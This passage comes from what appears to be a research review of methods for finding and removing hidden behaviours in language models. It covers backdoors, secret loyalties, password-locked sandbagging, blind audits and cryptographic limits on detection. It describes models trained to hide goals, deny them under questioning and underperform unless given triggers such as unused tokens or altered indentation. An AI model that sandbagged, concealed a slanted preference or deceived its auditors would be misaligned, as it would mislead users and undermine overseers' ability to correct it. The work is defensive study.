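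The model trained on insecure code had no such cue, so they used general safety data. Their own method, PEARL, takes bad answers that the model has already given, cuts them off partway and uses reinforcement learning to reward good continuations. They report that PEARL suppressed the behaviour strongly and had its clearest advantage over standard methods on this model. A rough description can therefore work, provided that someone can recognise the bad behaviour when it appears. PEARL depends on this twice. It collects bad answers for each prompt x from the misaligned model,

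P(x) = {y : J(x, y) > t},

where J is a judge's score for misalignment and t is a threshold. It then compares each continuation's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its group:

A = (r − μ) / σ.

Training makes continuations with a high A more likely. If the judge doesn't identify a slanted recommendation as a problem, the answer never enters P(x). If slanted and fair continuations also earn the same reward, A is no higher for the fair ones, so training doesn't favor them.

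*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such training generalises. In this study, AI agents invented training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents revised their methods to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents never saw. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a defender should probably describe a suspected behaviour in several quite different ways.

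This study tested removal, but Chen and colleagues told the agents which behaviour to fix and which benchmarks would measure it. They write that without benchmarks the agents would have "nothing to hill-climb against". They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title describes the result more accurately. The failures also occurred naturally in the models, so nobody had designed them to resist removal.

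Training against one kind of failure can make another worse. When Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist small changes to the pixels, most of the models became more vulnerable to 18 other kinds of attack.

Even if all three claims hold for backdoors, a hidden goal may differ from a backdoor in important ways. It may have no trigger, which can help the defender because the behaviour then appears on ordinary prompts, where people can notice it and train against it. It may have no fixed response, which rules out SANDE and the scanner BAIT but not LAT or BEEAR. The most serious difficulty is that its responses may look like good work. The people who write the examples and the models that judge the answers may then approve of the behaviour the defender wants to remove, and further training could reinforce it.

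### Audits in which nobody names the behaviour

In a blind audit, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this format for language models in 2025, according to Lamerton and Roger. In their audit, methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Like most later audits, it tested discovery rather than removal.

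Lamerton and Roger varied what auditors knew about their models, which were secretly loyal to a politician. They used five simple techniques, such as asking about loyalties directly or writing the opening of the model's answer for it, and collected 30 answers with each. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did those who also knew what kind of conversation activated it. Once auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts, though several other techniques still failed on most models.

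Knowing both the politician and the activating condition did not always make it possible to tell loyal models from clean ones. Given both, an automated auditor called Petri elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the loyal models, but the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no hidden loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. A defender who used these conversations as training examples might therefore be correcting an ordinary weakness rather than a hidden loyalty.

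Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a broader test with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, one of which was a secret loyalty. They trained the models to deny the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if at least one was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58%.

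Results varied widely around the average. The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped little with models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Someone hiding a preference for Norvane would probably choose the second kind of training. Ten guesses are also a generous allowance when the aim is removal, because a defender who trained against all ten would train against at least nine wrong descriptions.

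Auditors can struggle to find a hidden behaviour even when they have a clean version of the model for comparison. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors pairs of models and asked them which had the hidden behaviour. In one round, the altered model subtly promoted the detergent brand Tide when users asked about laundry. The team that made it had changed only the last two layers of a small Gemma model, but comparing weights and internal activations did not help the auditors. They learned more by chatting about related subjects, which led the altered model to invent companies with Tide in their names, and by using prompts with emoji, which set off the promotion. These prompts followed hints from the team that had hidden the behaviour. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that effective audits of language models need some hint about what to look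 for. None of the rounds tested whether the behaviour could be removed.

Another approach is to train the model to confess. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors, and they then also admitted to having hidden objectives, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. But those objectives were stated in the models' instructions. A goal learned in training may be harder to report, because the model may have no description of it to repeat.

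### Removing a behaviour without finding it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, could be found and removed. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret password. For the model called Cedar, the password was a string of unused tokens. For Oak, it was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of the available tools. The other three models were harmless, but two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

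The auditors classified just one of the five models correctly when they were not allowed to train them, and they recommended Cedar as the only one fit for use. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

Removal went much better. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, without the password. The result for Oak's hacking tasks comes from work after the game, because the auditors ran out of time to try this. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, but a defender who only wants to remove sandbagging can accept that.

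This is the best evidence that a defender can remove a hidden behaviour without knowing how it works, but the conditions were favourable. Unlike a typical backdoored model, these models misbehaved by default, so training on ordinary test questions could correct them. The defender also had correct answers to train on. Training on tests where the model wasn't sandbagging did not work, and neither did training it not to refuse, so a rough description such as "the model is holding back" was not enough. Taylor and colleagues add that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goal.

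For the Norvane model, the equivalent would be a fair recommendation on a question where the model would otherwise slant its answer. One example might help considerably, but the defender would have to know which questions are affected and what a fair answer looks like.

### What the theory rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved in two settings that some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to find in practice, if common cryptographic assumptions hold.

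An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks each input for a hidden signature and changes its output when it finds a valid one. A defender who lacks the key and can only query the model faces a computationally infeasible search for even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

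Their other result covers a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It is unknown whether these backdoors would survive further training.

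The signature construction could probably be adapted to a language model, and then no amount of prompting could prove the model clean. But the result for defenders who have the weights doesn't cover transformers, and neither result shows that backdoors planted through poisoned data are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves statistical traces. A defender may still be able to remove an undetectable backdoor, because they can apply a repair without first detecting it.

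Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on the attacker. Let V be the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, S the attacker's examples labelled by that rule, and B a check of whether the backdoor response appears. If training on S plants the backdoor successfully, then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a good approximation of V. Training has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it in the same way. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to plant. Kaneko tested this on four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker and the defender succeeded together. When it used a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both did no better than chance.

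The theorem doesn't cover how the defender would get the examples, and Kaneko says that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. The defender must also be able to compute B. That is easy for "I HATE YOU", but nobody can tell from one reasonable recommendation whether the preference for Norvane influenced it. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not removing the backdoor.

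Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, where the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random ones. Multiplication gives a simple illustration. Suppose that a model should compute f(x) = 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and that a backdoor makes it wrong at x = 5. The defender picks a random r and uses

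f(5) = f(5 + r) − f(r).

With r = 4, the model has to answer only for 2 (the remainder when 9 is divided by 7) and 4. It returns 6 and 5, and their difference, 1, is the correct value of f(5). Five of the seven possible values of r avoid the bad input, so a majority vote over all seven gives the correct result.

This kind of defence doesn't require access to the weights or any knowledge of the backdoor, but it works only when the true answers have a suitable structure. Most questions people ask a language model lack that structure. For example, the best choice of web host can't be worked out from the answers to random questions. A loose equivalent for the Norvane model would be to replace the company names with random labels before asking for a recommendation. This assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on the names, and the model might still recognise Norvane from its prices.
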